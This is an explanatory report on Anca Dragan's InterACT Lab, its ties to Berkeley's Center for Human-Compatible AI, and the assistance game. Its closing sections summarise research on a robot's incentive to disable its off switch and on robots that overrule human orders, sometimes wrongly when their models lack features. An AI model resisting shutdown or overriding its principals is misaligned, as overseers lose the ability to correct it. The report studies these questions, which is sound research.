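# The InterACT Lab and the Center for Human-Compatible AI: people, joint papers and the assistance game

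## How is the InterACT Lab connected to CHAI?

The roboticist Anca Dragan founded and runs the InterACT Lab, and she has been a co-principal investigator of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) since it opened in August 2016. She shares responsibility for CHAI's research with several other professors, including its leader, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. The InterACT Lab is a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, that studies how robots and other AI agents can work with people. CHAI is a larger research center on the same campus, with members at several universities. It aims to ensure that AI systems benefit people, including systems that may one day be more capable than people.

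The InterACT Lab is formally connected to CHAI through Dragan. CHAI is something like a federation of professors who each run their own group, and the lab is hers. The informal connection is stronger, because Dragan and Russell both advised a few of the same doctoral students. One of those students and his advisers formulated the assistance game, the model at the center of CHAI's technical work.

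Dragan's descriptions of her lab have widened over the years. L4DC's *Anca Dragan*, a biography for a conference on learning and control from her time as an assistant professor, describes the lab's work as human-robot interaction. Its algorithms were to "move beyond the robot's function in isolation" and take account of the people around the machine, in applications such as assistive robots, manufacturing and autonomous cars. Underline's *Anca Dragan*, a later biography on a site that hosts conference talks, adds large language models and recommender systems. There she says that AI alignment, meaning getting AI agents to do what people actually want, has been one of the lab's core problems since its inception. CITRIS's *Anca Dragan*, a profile at a University of California research institute, gives much the same account. The word "alignment" may be a later label for the early work, but the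 problem is recognizably the same, since a robot can hardly work around a person without some idea of what that person wants.

### The ideas the two groups share

A reward function assigns a number to each situation or action, and the agent tries to maximize the total over time. Designers leave things out of these functions. At CHAI's launch, Russell gave the example of a household robot that is told to clean the bath and uses a white dress as a rag, because it lacks the information that a clean dress is worth more than a clean bath. A reward function that fails to capture what its designer wanted is called a misspecified objective.

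In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a machine infers a reward function from someone's behavior, whereas the usual procedure starts with a reward function and works out how to behave. Russell gave the example of a robot that watches a person get out of bed and noisily make a latte. The robot learns something about how much that person values coffee at that hour.

The inference depends on a human model, which is an assumption about how people's actions depend on what they want. If the model leaves out mistakes, the machine will treat every mistake as a preference. For example, it will infer that a driver who missed an exit wanted to stay on the highway. A common alternative is to treat people as noisily rational, meaning that they are more likely to choose better actions but sometimes make mistakes. The probability of an action is usually modeled as proportional to exp(β × value), where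 β measures how reliably the person picks the better option.

Suppose coffee is worth 2 to someone and tea is worth 1. With β = 0, the person is equally likely to choose either. With β = 1, they choose coffee about 73% of the time, and with β = 5, more than 99% of the time. The machine observes only that the person chose coffee, and how strong that evidence is about their tastes depends on the β it assumes.

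In an assistance game, a person and a machine both try to maximize the person's reward function, but only the person knows that function at the start. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Our People* page, doctoral student Dylan Hadfield-Menell and his advisers, including Dragan, first formally described the game in 2016. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL).

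### The founding of CHAI

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that had made risks from advanced AI a major priority for 2016, funded the launch. It recommended a grant of $5,555,550 to UC Berkeley over five years, or about $1.1 million a year. Russell estimated that the center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and roughly $7 million a year later on, so the grant would cover more than half of the first year's budget and about a sixth of the later annual budget.

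Open Philanthropy's funding was still decisive. Russell had other funds for himself and his students: about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the US defense research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. But he had committed most of that money, or soon would, and Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a center without substantial new funding. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but Open Philanthropy did not wait for the outcome because it thought those grants were very competitive. It estimated a 50% chance that two years later the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with one or more of its technical advisers.

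Seven professors joined Russell as co-principal investigators:

- **UC Berkeley:** Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan in computer science, and Tom Griffiths in psychology and cognitive science
- **Cornell University:** Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern, both computer scientists
- **University of Michigan:** Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja, both computer scientists

Dragan was the only assistant professor among them. The funder justified the grant by saying that an academic center would be valuable for building up a new field and that Russell was more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of. It made no separate case for Dragan or for research on robots.

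Open Philanthropy expected the center might take up four research topics, none of which was about robots either. The first was value alignment through, for example, inverse reinforcement learning from several kinds of sources, such as text and video. The second was how to handle value functions that depend on terms with no complete definition, like "health" or "death". The third was the structure of human value systems, given that people are inconsistent and can only do limited computation. The fourth was a group of conceptual questions about ideal value systems, tradeoffs among people, and the stability of values over time. The first and third are still close to Dragan's field, because anyone who builds a robot to help people has to learn what they want from behavior that is often inconsistent.

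CHAI has its own staff, research scientists, postdoctoral fellows and interns, but its faculty have appointments and research programs elsewhere. By September 2026 it had ten faculty members, including all of the original seven co-principal investigators except Halpern. Griffiths had moved to Princeton. CHAI also had about thirty affiliates, among them philosophers, economists and a sociologist. A professor's membership in CHAI is weak evidence of what their students work on, so one has to look at the students themselves.

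### The people who belonged to both

The table lists the main students and postdocs who link, or may link, Dragan with CHAI. Their advisers and positions come from CHAI's biographies, except for Dorsa Sadigh's current rank, which comes from the *People* page of her group, Stanford ILIAD.

| Person | Time at Berkeley | Advisers or mentors | Later post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | PhD, 2013–2020 | Dragan, Abbeel, Russell | Assistant professor, MIT |
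| Lawrence Chan | PhD student | Dragan, Russell | METR, an evaluator of AI models |
| Micah Carroll | PhD student from 2020 | Dragan, Russell | Still on CHAI's list of students |
| Erdem Biyik | Postdoc, 2022–2023 | Dragan, Russell | Assistant professor, University of Southern California |
| Jaime Fisac | PhD, 2013–2018 | Dragan and Griffiths, for work on CIRL | Assistant professor, Princeton |
| Dorsa Sadigh | PhD, 2012–2017 | No name given | Associate professor, Stanford |
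| Rohin Shah | PhD, 2014–2020 | No name given | Google DeepMind |
| Smitha Milli | PhD, 2017–2022 | No name given | Meta's FAIR laboratory |
| Cassidy Laidlaw | PhD student from 2020 | No name given | Still on CHAI's list of students |

The people with certain ties to both the InterACT Lab and CHAI are Hadfield-Menell, Chan, Carroll and Biyik. Hadfield-Menell's ties matter most for the history of ideas, because his doctoral work produced the assistance game and, in 2017, a study with his advisers of when a robot will let a person switch it off. Biyik wrote his doctorate at Stanford under Sadigh, a Berkeley graduate and CHAI alumna, then came to Berkeley to work with Dragan and Russell.

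Fisac worked under Dragan and Griffiths, alongside Hadfield-Menell and another student, Vael Gates, on solving the assistance game using models of people from cognitive science. The Center for Human-Compatible AI does not say who formally supervised his doctorate. The evidence for Sadigh's tie to Dragan is indirect. In her Underline biography, Dragan says she is proud of former students who have faculty positions at MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Princeton. She doesn't name them, but they probably include Sadigh, who is at Stanford, and Fisac, who is at Princeton.

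This report does not establish who advised Shah, Milli and Laidlaw. Their subjects are close to Dragan's, but Russell's own students work on these topics too, so the overlap doesn't show that Dragan supervised them. Shah spent the first years of his doctorate on program synthesis (the automatic writing of programs) and moved to CHAI in his fourth year, after he came to see AI safety as important. He then worked on systems that learn to assist a user without knowing at first what the user wants. Laidlaw works on methods for solving assistance games at larger scale.

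Some people with looser ties carried methods and habits between the groups, though none had Dragan and Russell as joint advisers. Steven Wang worked with Dragan and Fisac as an undergraduate on predicting people's movements with a measure of confidence, and later became a research engineer at CHAI. Michael McDonald did undergraduate research with Abbeel and Hadfield-Menell, interned at CHAI, and then planned a master's degree under Dragan. Gates, whose adviser was Griffiths, worked with Dragan and others on a study of how people think a decision should balance the preferences of several parties.

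The overlap is small relative to CHAI as a whole. In September 2026, CHAI listed 21 graduate students. Twelve name Russell as an adviser in their biographies, and one of them, Carroll, also names Dragan. Another student names only Abbeel, and the other eight name nobody at Berkeley. None of the thirteen students who began their doctorates in 2021 or later names Dragan. Of the seven research fellows, five work with Russell and none reports working with Dragan.

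Russell also shares students with professors other than Dragan. Five of his twelve current students have a second adviser, each a different professor: Claire Tomlin, Jiantao Jiao, Nika Haghtalab, Sanjit Seshia and Dragan. Dragan is more prominent among CHAI's former doctoral students, two of whom name her as an adviser, while five name Russell. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that the connection was closer in CHAI's first years than it is now.

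These counts may be unreliable because several of the biographies are years old. One still says that a faculty member will move to Princeton in July 2018. Students who name no adviser may also have worked with Dragan. Jessy Lin, one of the eight who name nobody, was the lead author of a paper on inferring rewards from language that is listed among Dragan's presentations on Underline. The count of one student therefore probably understates Dragan's involvement. But even if all eight were her students, which is most unlikely, she would have nine to Russell's twelve.

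CHAI doesn't list everyone from the lab, either. Andreea Bobu completed a doctorate with Dragan in 2023 on aligning robots' internal representations with people's, then took a faculty post at MIT. Bobu is not listed among CHAI's graduate students or alumni, although the subject would have suited the center well.

### Two reasons for working on the same problem

At the launch, Russell said he was concerned about machines that might surpass people. He worried that machines take their objectives literally and that future systems might run critical infrastructure. He dismissed the evil robots of science fiction. He wanted AI to stay under human control "despite capabilities that may eventually exceed our own", and he wanted formal proofs that it would.

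Dragan gave other reasons in *Anca Dragan*, a profile on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. She was "highly skeptical" that one could extrapolate from current progress to "general AI" anytime soon. But she worried that current methods do not let designers build agents that avoid negative side effects, and that such effects could be catastrophic for society even when the AI is narrow. The statement is undated, but the profile gives her title as associate professor. She was an assistant professor in 2016, so she probably wrote it some time after CHAI's founding.

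Social media is an example of the narrow kind of harm. In UC Tech News' *AI agents that do what we want*, Dragan mentioned a study that found that the ranking algorithm of X, formerly Twitter, tended to suggest posts likely to provoke emotional or angry responses, especially on politics. A system can cause this kind of harm without general intelligence if it pursues the wrong objective across a very large number of users.

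The difference in motive mattered less to the technical work than one might expect. Both professors start from the problem of a misspecified objective, which can arise whether or not a machine is more intelligent than its owner. In the Future of Life Institute's *Anca Dragan Interview* (2017), given a few months after CHAI opened, Dragan spoke for her colleagues as well as herself ("At Berkeley, we think"). She said that agents should not take their objectives for granted, because people are known to be bad at specifying them. Agents should instead stay uncertain, work with people to check what the objective is, and treat human input as evidence about it. This is close to a plain description of the assistance game, and one can accept it without an opinion on when general AI will arrive.

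The two starting points lead to somewhat different research questions. Someone who expects machines to surpass people will want guarantees that still hold after that happens. The interests that Dragan listed for the Future of Life Institute lean toward how actual people and learning systems behave. They include human biases and suboptimal choices, and the robustness of learned rewards and of models that predict what people will do. She also listed assistive agents that empower people without inferring their intentions, which differs noticeably from inverse reinforcement learning, where the goal is to infer what the person wants.

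### Dragan's move to Google DeepMind

Dragan has since gone on leave from Berkeley to head AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. The date of the move is uncertain, but she was there by October 2024, when she and a former CHAI student co-wrote a report on the safety team's work, *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024). In the Underline biography, she describes leading teams responsible for the safety of Google's current Gemini models and for preparing for more capable ones. The work also includes the company's rules for managing severe risks. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the third version of these rules.

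Dragan's earlier skepticism seems at odds with a 2025 company post. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) says that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can at least match people in most kinds of mental work, "could be here within the coming years". She may well have changed her mind, as many researchers did in the years between. But the post has four authors and speaks for a company, so it is weaker evidence of her own forecast than her earlier first-person statement.

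After the move, Dragan continued to work on the lab's old problem of modeling the human. In the abstract for her talk *Lessons from aligning robots to human preferences*, she argues that the reward models behind large pretrained models fail to capture what people value, because they pick up confounding variables that are easier to learn and because they misinterpret human feedback. The second cause is the lab's old problem applied to raters' feedback. She asks which lessons about learning good reward functions in robotics might carry over.

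DeepMind also employs several people who were at CHAI. Shah was still on its AGI safety team in July 2026 (Shah and Farquhar, 2026, *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*). The Center for Human-Compatible AI lists DeepMind as the employer of three more of its former students and fellows, Michael Dennis, Alex Turner and Scott Emmons, though they may not all work under Dragan.

Dragan has kept her positions at Berkeley. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI's profile, *Anca Dragan*, listed her as both director of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind and associate professor at UC Berkeley. In September 2026 CHAI still listed her as a faculty member and founder of the InterACT Lab. In her fullest statement, the Underline biography, which dates from 2025 at the latest, she writes that she runs the lab and is "still" a co-principal investigator of CHAI.

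## How much of the assistance game came from human-robot interaction research?

Human-robot interaction research probably shaped how the assistance game treats teaching, but the underlying problem came from Russell's worry about misspecified objectives, and the basic method came from inverse reinforcement learning, which he had helped to found. Dragan's earlier research dealt with how people try to work out a robot's goal from its movements. The assistance game reverses the roles, so the robot tries to work out what a person wants. The evidence for her influence comes mostly from comparing the papers, plus some recollections by Hadfield-Menell.

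### The game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two faults in having a robot use IRL to infer a person's reward function and then maximize it. The first is that a robot that watches someone drink coffee every morning could come to want coffee itself. This is easy to fix by having the robot maximize reward for the person. The harder fault is that standard IRL assumes people act as efficiently as they would if nobody were watching. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee would also explain the steps and point out the spare coffee, and the robot might ask what a button does.

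They therefore defined a game for two players, a human H and a robot R. It has these parts:

- **S**, the possible states of the world
- **A^H and A^R**, the actions available to the human and the robot
- **T**, the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions
- **Θ**, the set of possible reward parameters, one of which, θ, describes what this human wants
- **R(s, a^H, a^R; θ)**, the reward for a state and a pair of actions, given θ
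- **P₀**, a probability distribution over the starting state and θ, which both players know
- **γ**, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less

The starting state and θ are drawn from P₀, and only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions and then see the other's action. Both receive the same reward, but only the human sees it, as Hadfield-Menell explained in an interview with Filan (2021), another of Russell's students. The human benefits from teaching and the robot from learning, even though the rules don't directly reward either.

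### Why the robot only has to remember its belief

Games in which partners share a goal but see different things are very hard to solve. General algorithms take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem, because each player may have to act on its whole history of private observations. In CIRL, the only private information is θ, which the human sees once, at the start.

Hadfield-Menell and his coauthors used this to turn the game into a POMDP, a problem with a single decision maker. That decision maker is a coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule of the form "if θ is this, do that". The human, who knows θ, follows the rule. Only θ is hidden from the coordinator, so the POMDP has |S| × |Θ| states. For example, a world with 100 states and 10 possible reward functions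 gives a POMDP with 1,000 states.

They proved that for any pair of strategies in the game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same total reward. In a POMDP, the best choice depends on the past only through the current belief, meaning the probabilities assigned to the hidden states. An optimal robot therefore needs only the current state of the world and its belief about θ. The human can track that belief too, because the human has seen everything the robot has seen.

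The reduced problem is still hard because the coordinator has so many rules to choose from. With 4 human actions and 10 possible reward functions, it must choose among 4¹⁰ rules, just over a million, at every step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues later removed this exponential growth in computation in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

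The robot also needs to know how to update its belief, which depends on the human's strategy. An action is evidence for one reward function over another only if the human would have acted differently under the other. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), which still uses assistance games, describes this dependence on the whole human policy as a distinctive feature of these games.

### Why an expert is not the best teacher

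The paper's other main result concerns apprenticeship, in which the robot first learns alongside a human and then works alone. Once alone, the robot gets no more information about θ, so its best policy is to act as though θ were equal to the average of its belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used an example about office supplies to show what the human should do during the learning phase.

The human can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and at first every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above 0.5, and one of each only if it is exactly 0.5. A robot that expects this behavior responds to two staples by making 90 staples, and to one of each by making 50 of each.

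Suppose θ = 0.49, so that staples are very slightly better. The human can act as an expert or as a teacher:

| | Human makes | Value now | Robot then makes | Value later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| Teacher | 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The teacher gives up 0.02 immediately and gains 4.10 later. The expert's choice is correct in isolation, but it leads the robot to greatly overestimate how much the human cares about staples.

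In his doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when teaching is worthwhile. If the human makes two staples, the total is 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ). If the human makes one staple and one paperclip, the total is 51 of each, worth 51θ + 51(1 − θ) = 51 whatever θ is. The two options are equal when 92(1 − θ) = 51, or θ = 41/92, about 0.446. The human should make two staples below this threshold and, by symmetry, two paperclips above 51/92, about 0.554. Between the thresholds, they should make one of each.

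The robot has no reason to change its strategy in response. If the human makes two staples, the average θ is now about 0.22, and making 90 staples is still best. If the human makes one of each, the average is 0.5, and making 50 of each is best. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, which is not true of the expert strategy.

The gain in this example is small. Teaching changes the human's action for only about 11% of possible values of θ and raises the average total from 69 to about 69.3. The example proves that an expert demonstration can be suboptimal, but it doesn't establish whether the difference matters in practice.

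### The grid experiment

Hadfield-Menell and his coauthors simulated a robot moving around a grid. A simulated human steered the robot for the first half of the game, and then the robot started from a random square and steered itself. The reward for each square was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, each of which measured closeness to some point on the map. The robot was given the locations of the points but had to infer the weights, θ.

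An exact best response for the human would have taken too long to compute, so they used an approximation. It relies on a result from the IRL literature that two policies with the same average feature totals earn the same reward. The teacher first works out φ_θ, the feature totals that the robot would expect on average from someone with weights θ. It then chooses the path τ, with feature totals φ(τ), that maximizes

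φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

The first term is the reward collected along the path, and the second is a penalty, scaled by η, for showing the robot features that would mislead it. In one example, the expert goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns about that spot and little else. The teacher visits both good areas.

They tested each combination of teaching style and number of features on 500 randomly drawn reward functions. The main measure was regret, the reward that the robot loses by acting on its inferred weights instead of the true ones. According to figures in Hadfield-Menell's thesis, instructive demonstrations cut regret from 11.3 to 0.2 with three features, and from 16.1 to 4.3 with ten. They also did better on the other two measures, which were the distance between the inferred and true rewards and the difference in the behavior that each would produce. The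 effects had F statistics above 962, where a value near 1 would suggest no effect. With ten features, though, the distance between the inferred and true rewards only fell from 15.3 to 13.3, so the robot acted much better even though its estimate of the rewards was still poor.

The robot in these tests modeled the human as noisily rational. The experimenters varied how reliable the robot assumed the human to be, and regret was lowest at an intermediate level. A robot that assumes random behavior learns nothing from a demonstration, while one that assumes perfect behavior cannot distinguish between the many reward functions that have the same best path.

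No people took part in the experiment, and the simulated teacher knew which algorithm the robot was using, which real users seldom know. The theory has a similar weakness because the optimal pair of strategies assumes that the players can coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can program a person to follow such a plan.

Hadfield-Menell later gave Filan an example of how this could go wrong. A person steering through a maze to teach a robot could ignore the maze and use left and right moves as a binary code for their reward function. The code could convey almost any amount of information, but a robot that made a small decoding error might minimize what the person wants. An ordinary demonstration conveys less but is more robust, because the robot only has to assume that people can more or less do what they want.

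### Inverse reinforcement learning and hidden goals

The assistance game's clearest ancestor is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which gave cooperative IRL (CIRL) its name. Russell wrote about learning reward functions from behavior in 1998 and developed IRL with Andrew Ng in 2000. Abbeel and Ng applied it to apprenticeship learning in 2004. CIRL includes this earlier work as a special case, because standard IRL is the robot's best response to a human who demonstrates as an expert. In his thesis, Hadfield-Menell called IRL the technical starting point for his analysis. The reduction to a POMDP came from control theory, where Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis had published the coordinator method in 2013.

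The idea of assisting someone whose goal is hidden also predates the assistance game. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes an assistant that sees a person's actions but not their goal. The person and the assistant take turns, and all rewards are from the person's point of view. The assistant has to infer the goal from the history of actions and choose the help that maximizes expected reward. A first version appeared in 2007. In the 2014 version, the researchers tested the assistant in two game-like computer environments and in a tool for finding folders on a computer, so the idea did not depend on robots.

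The two models differ mainly in how they treat the person. In Fern and colleagues' model, the person follows a fixed policy that depends only on the current state and the goal. The policy need not be optimal, but it is part of the environment and can't change in response to the assistant's learning, so the person has no way to teach the assistant. In CIRL, the person is a player who can choose actions for their effect on the robot's belief. This was the largest conceptual step beyond the earlier model, and the one to which Dragan's previous work is most relevant.

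### Legible motion

Before she came to Berkeley, Dragan studied how a robot can move so that people understand what it is doing. In her doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) pointed out that robots usually plan their motion as if they were alone, even though in a collaboration someone is watching and interpreting it. Hadfield-Menell and his coauthors made much the same criticism of IRL, which assumes that the human acts as if alone even though a robot is watching and interpreting the human's actions.

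Suppose a robot arm is reaching for one of two bottles. A predictable movement is the efficient one that an observer would expect if they knew the goal. A legible movement lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it early. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) found that the two can conflict. The arm may have to swing out to the right, which is less efficient, to show that it is reaching for the bottle on the right.

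Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), turned this into an algorithm. Their model of the observer starts from a cost C for each path and assumes that the probability of a path is proportional to exp(−C). Let V_G(q) be the lowest cost of reaching goal G from position q. When the robot has moved from its start S to a point Q, the observer's probability for goal G is proportional to

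P(G) × exp(−C[S→Q] − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

This compares the lowest-cost path to G through Q with the lowest-cost path to G from the start. If the robot's path so far would be a big detour on the way to G, G is probably not its goal. For example, if the path adds 0.5 to the cost of reaching the right-hand bottle and 2 to the cost of reaching the left-hand one, and both were equally likely at first, the observer should be about 82% confident that the robot is reaching for the right-hand bottle.

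The legibility of a movement is the average probability that the observer assigns to the true goal as the movement unfolds, with more weight on the early part. The algorithm starts from the most predictable path and changes it step by step to increase this score. Because it can exaggerate the movement without limit, Dragan and Srinivasa capped how far the movement could depart from the most predictable path. In a study with 297 usable responses, people watched videos of seven movements and stopped each video when they felt sure of the goal. Legibility improved as the cap rose to 40, but not beyond that. In a follow-up with 90 people, viewers were less confident about the goal with a cap of 320 than with a cap of 40.

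Legible movement closely resembles CIRL, because in both an actor knows something that an observer doesn't and gives up some efficiency to help the observer infer it. The predictable movement corresponds to the expert demonstration, and the legible one to the instructive demonstration. In the 2016 paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called their approximate method "analogous" to this kind of work, because it too picks actions that are informative to an observer.

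Still, the analogy to legible motion doesn't establish that CIRL came from it. The CIRL paper uses the same word for research on choosing informative phrases in natural language, and it discusses a separate literature on optimal teaching. The methods also differ, because Dragan and Srinivasa had the robot maximize legibility, while in CIRL the human communicates only because it leads to more reward. The exponential model of behavior is weak evidence of a link, because IRL researchers were already using it.

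### Interaction as a game

Dragan later described most of her research as the study of one general game (*Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, 2017). In this game, the human and the robot each have a reward function with its own hidden parameters, and each reward depends on what both of them do. The assistance game is the case in which the robot's reward is the human's. Other cases include driving, where an autonomous car and a human driver have different reward functions.

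Solving the full game is usually intractable, so she and her collaborators had tried a series of simplifications. In one study, 234 people worked with a simulated robot on traveling salesman problems, in which the pair had to visit a set of targets as quickly as possible. The robot assumed that its partner would follow the best joint plan. One version stuck to its original plan whatever the person did. Another made a new plan each time the person reached a target, and teams with this robot finished significantly faster. A third version, which predicted the person's next target and replanned in advance, did better still. The task is a cooperative game with a shared reward, but the robot knows the reward from the start.

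CIRL does not appear to have been another application of Dragan's general game. Her overview came out a year after CIRL, and she wrote that its common formalism can be seen as the source of the earlier studies "in retrospect". The overview also cites CIRL for the difference between experts and teachers, which she illustrated with a gymnastics coach who exaggerates a move to teach it. CIRL may have had some influence on her game. Dragan wrote that her robots communicated because she had built communication into their objectives, and that it ought to follow from solving the interaction well. In CIRL, communication already arose that way.

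Other roboticists reached a similar description at about the same time. In *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017) also presented their past work as a two-player game with incomplete information. In one version, the robot shares the human's reward function but doesn't know what it is, which is very close to an assistance game. In another, the robot has a better plan than the person and tries to guide them toward it, so the two have different rewards. They too recognized the common framework only "in hindsight". Srinivasa, who had supervised Dragan's thesis, co-wrote the paper, so the two groups were not independent. The similarity suggests that the game was a natural way for this community to think by 2017, but it doesn't show that they thought that way before CIRL.

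### What Hadfield-Menell remembers

Hadfield-Menell traces the first step toward the assistance game to someone other than Dragan. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, a Future of Life Institute interview from the fifth year of his doctorate, he said that he began in robotics. Toward the end of his first year, his adviser returned from a sabbatical and started talking about value alignment and existential risk, and about a year later Hadfield-Menell made the subject his main focus. He did not name the adviser, but it was most likely Russell, since Hadfield-Menell started his doctorate in 2013 and Dragan was at Carnegie Mellon until 2015. He also said that he and Russell began by asking what it would mean, in theory, to do a good job of value alignment, and that this led to CIRL.

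There is similar evidence in a research proposal on the Future of Life Institute's website. The proposal includes plans for "a cooperative, game-theoretic extension of inverse reinforcement learning", which is almost a definition of CIRL. The institute was funding Russell when CHAI launched, and the CIRL paper acknowledges the institute's support. If the proposal was Russell's and came before the paper, the central idea existed before the details were worked out, and perhaps before Dragan was involved.

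Dragan, the paper's second author, still had more than a nominal part in it. She later co-chaired Hadfield-Menell's thesis committee with Russell. In the thesis, Hadfield-Menell thanked her for teaching him to be experimentally rigorous and for her insight into human-robot interaction. He thanked Russell for teaching him to do careful research and for discussing the bigger picture. Acknowledgments are usually generous, but these fit the paper. Its grid experiment has the format of a user study, with a hypothesis, manipulated variables, dependent measures and a "within-subjects design", although the subjects were 500 sets of random numbers rather than people. Dragan and Srinivasa had reported their study of legible motion in nearly the same way.

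On this evidence, Russell and Hadfield-Menell probably posed the problem as a cooperative game, and Dragan probably contributed most to the analysis of teaching and to the experiment. Outside accounts tend to give Russell more of the credit. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) described the general approach as most closely associated with him.

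The assistance game cannot have come from CHAI, because the four authors were already working together and their paper first appeared in June 2016, two months before the center launched. The thanks to CHAI in its acknowledgments were probably added later.

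## What did the joint papers show about when a machine should defer to people?

A machine should defer when it is unsure what a person wants and the person is likely to judge better than it would. Three papers from 2016 and 2017 derived this result and some of its limits. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell worked on all three, Abbeel on the first and third, and Smitha Milli on the second and third. The results mostly assume that the machine's model of people is roughly right, and much of the later criticism concerns cases where it isn't.

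### The off switch

A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the goal while it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for conditions under which a robot would leave the switch alone. Their robot is considering an action worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot has three choices:

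- **Act** without asking, which is worth E[U], the average value of U.
- **Switch itself off**, which is worth 0.
- **Wait** for the person, which is worth E[max(U, 0)] if the person is rational, because they allow the action when U is positive and press the switch when it is negative.

Waiting for a rational person is never worse than the other two choices, and it is strictly better if U could be either positive or negative. Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, while waiting is worth 6, because the person blocks the action when it would do harm.

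If the person makes the wrong choice with probability q, waiting is worth 6 − 10q, which beats acting only when q is below 0.4. The robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts is also 0.4, so with equal stakes on both sides, it should wait only if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 95% sure of its action should wait only for someone who errs less than 5% of the time, and a robot that is completely sure should wait only for someone who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and his coauthors gave the example that an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

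They also derived a formula for the case where the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the next best choice is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, π′ is its slope, and Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if the switch went off at random. The first term is what it gains because the person's choices depend on U. Without that dependence, waiting can't beat the better of the other two choices. An earlier approach by Nate Soares and colleagues could at best make a robot indifferent to its off switch.

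Making robots as uncertain as possible, as the formula might suggest, reduces the value they produce. In simulations, a robot that gave too little weight to good evidence about U had a stronger incentive to wait but produced less value. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

Some of these results rest on convenient assumptions about the robot's belief and the person's mistakes. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) allowed any distribution for both and proved that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

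### Learning from orders

The off-switch paper did not model where the robot's belief comes from. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that learns from a person's orders what that person wants. In each round the person orders an action, and the robot either follows the order or does something else. The reward is again a weighted sum of features, and only the person knows the weights.

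Any single order may be a mistake, but the robot can combine the evidence from many orders. As its estimate of the weights improves, it recognizes more bad orders and disobeys more often, until it obeys only when the order is the best available action. Milli and her coauthors called the extra reward it earns, compared with simply obeying, the autonomy advantage. In the limit, this equals all the reward that the person's mistakes would have lost. Less reliable people therefore gain more eventually, but they wait longer because their orders are noisier evidence.

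The paper includes proofs that a robot acting on the average of a correct belief never does worse, in expectation, than a blindly obedient one, and that the first robot always obeys only if the person is perfectly rational.

In the simulations, each round offered 10 actions with 10 features each. The experimenters drew the weights and features from standard normal distributions. The simulated person was noisily rational, with β = 0.5. The robot estimated the weights by maximum likelihood, choosing those that made the person's past orders most probable. It earned more than a blindly obedient robot and approached the maximum advantage, while its obedience fell.

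This estimate is not optimal in theory, but it has two useful properties that the theoretically optimal robot lacks. First, the robot will follow a person's first order if any set of weights would make that order the best choice. Second, a wrong assumption about how reliable the person is doesn't change the robot's actions, because the error only multiplies all the estimated weights by the same number.

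The results were worse when the robot's model left out something the person cared about. For example, if a person cares about noise but the robot's model covers only speed and cost, an order to take a slow, quiet route will look like a mistake, and the robot may overrule it. In the simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than a blindly obedient robot. Irrelevant extra features did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient, but it still reached the full advantage eventually.

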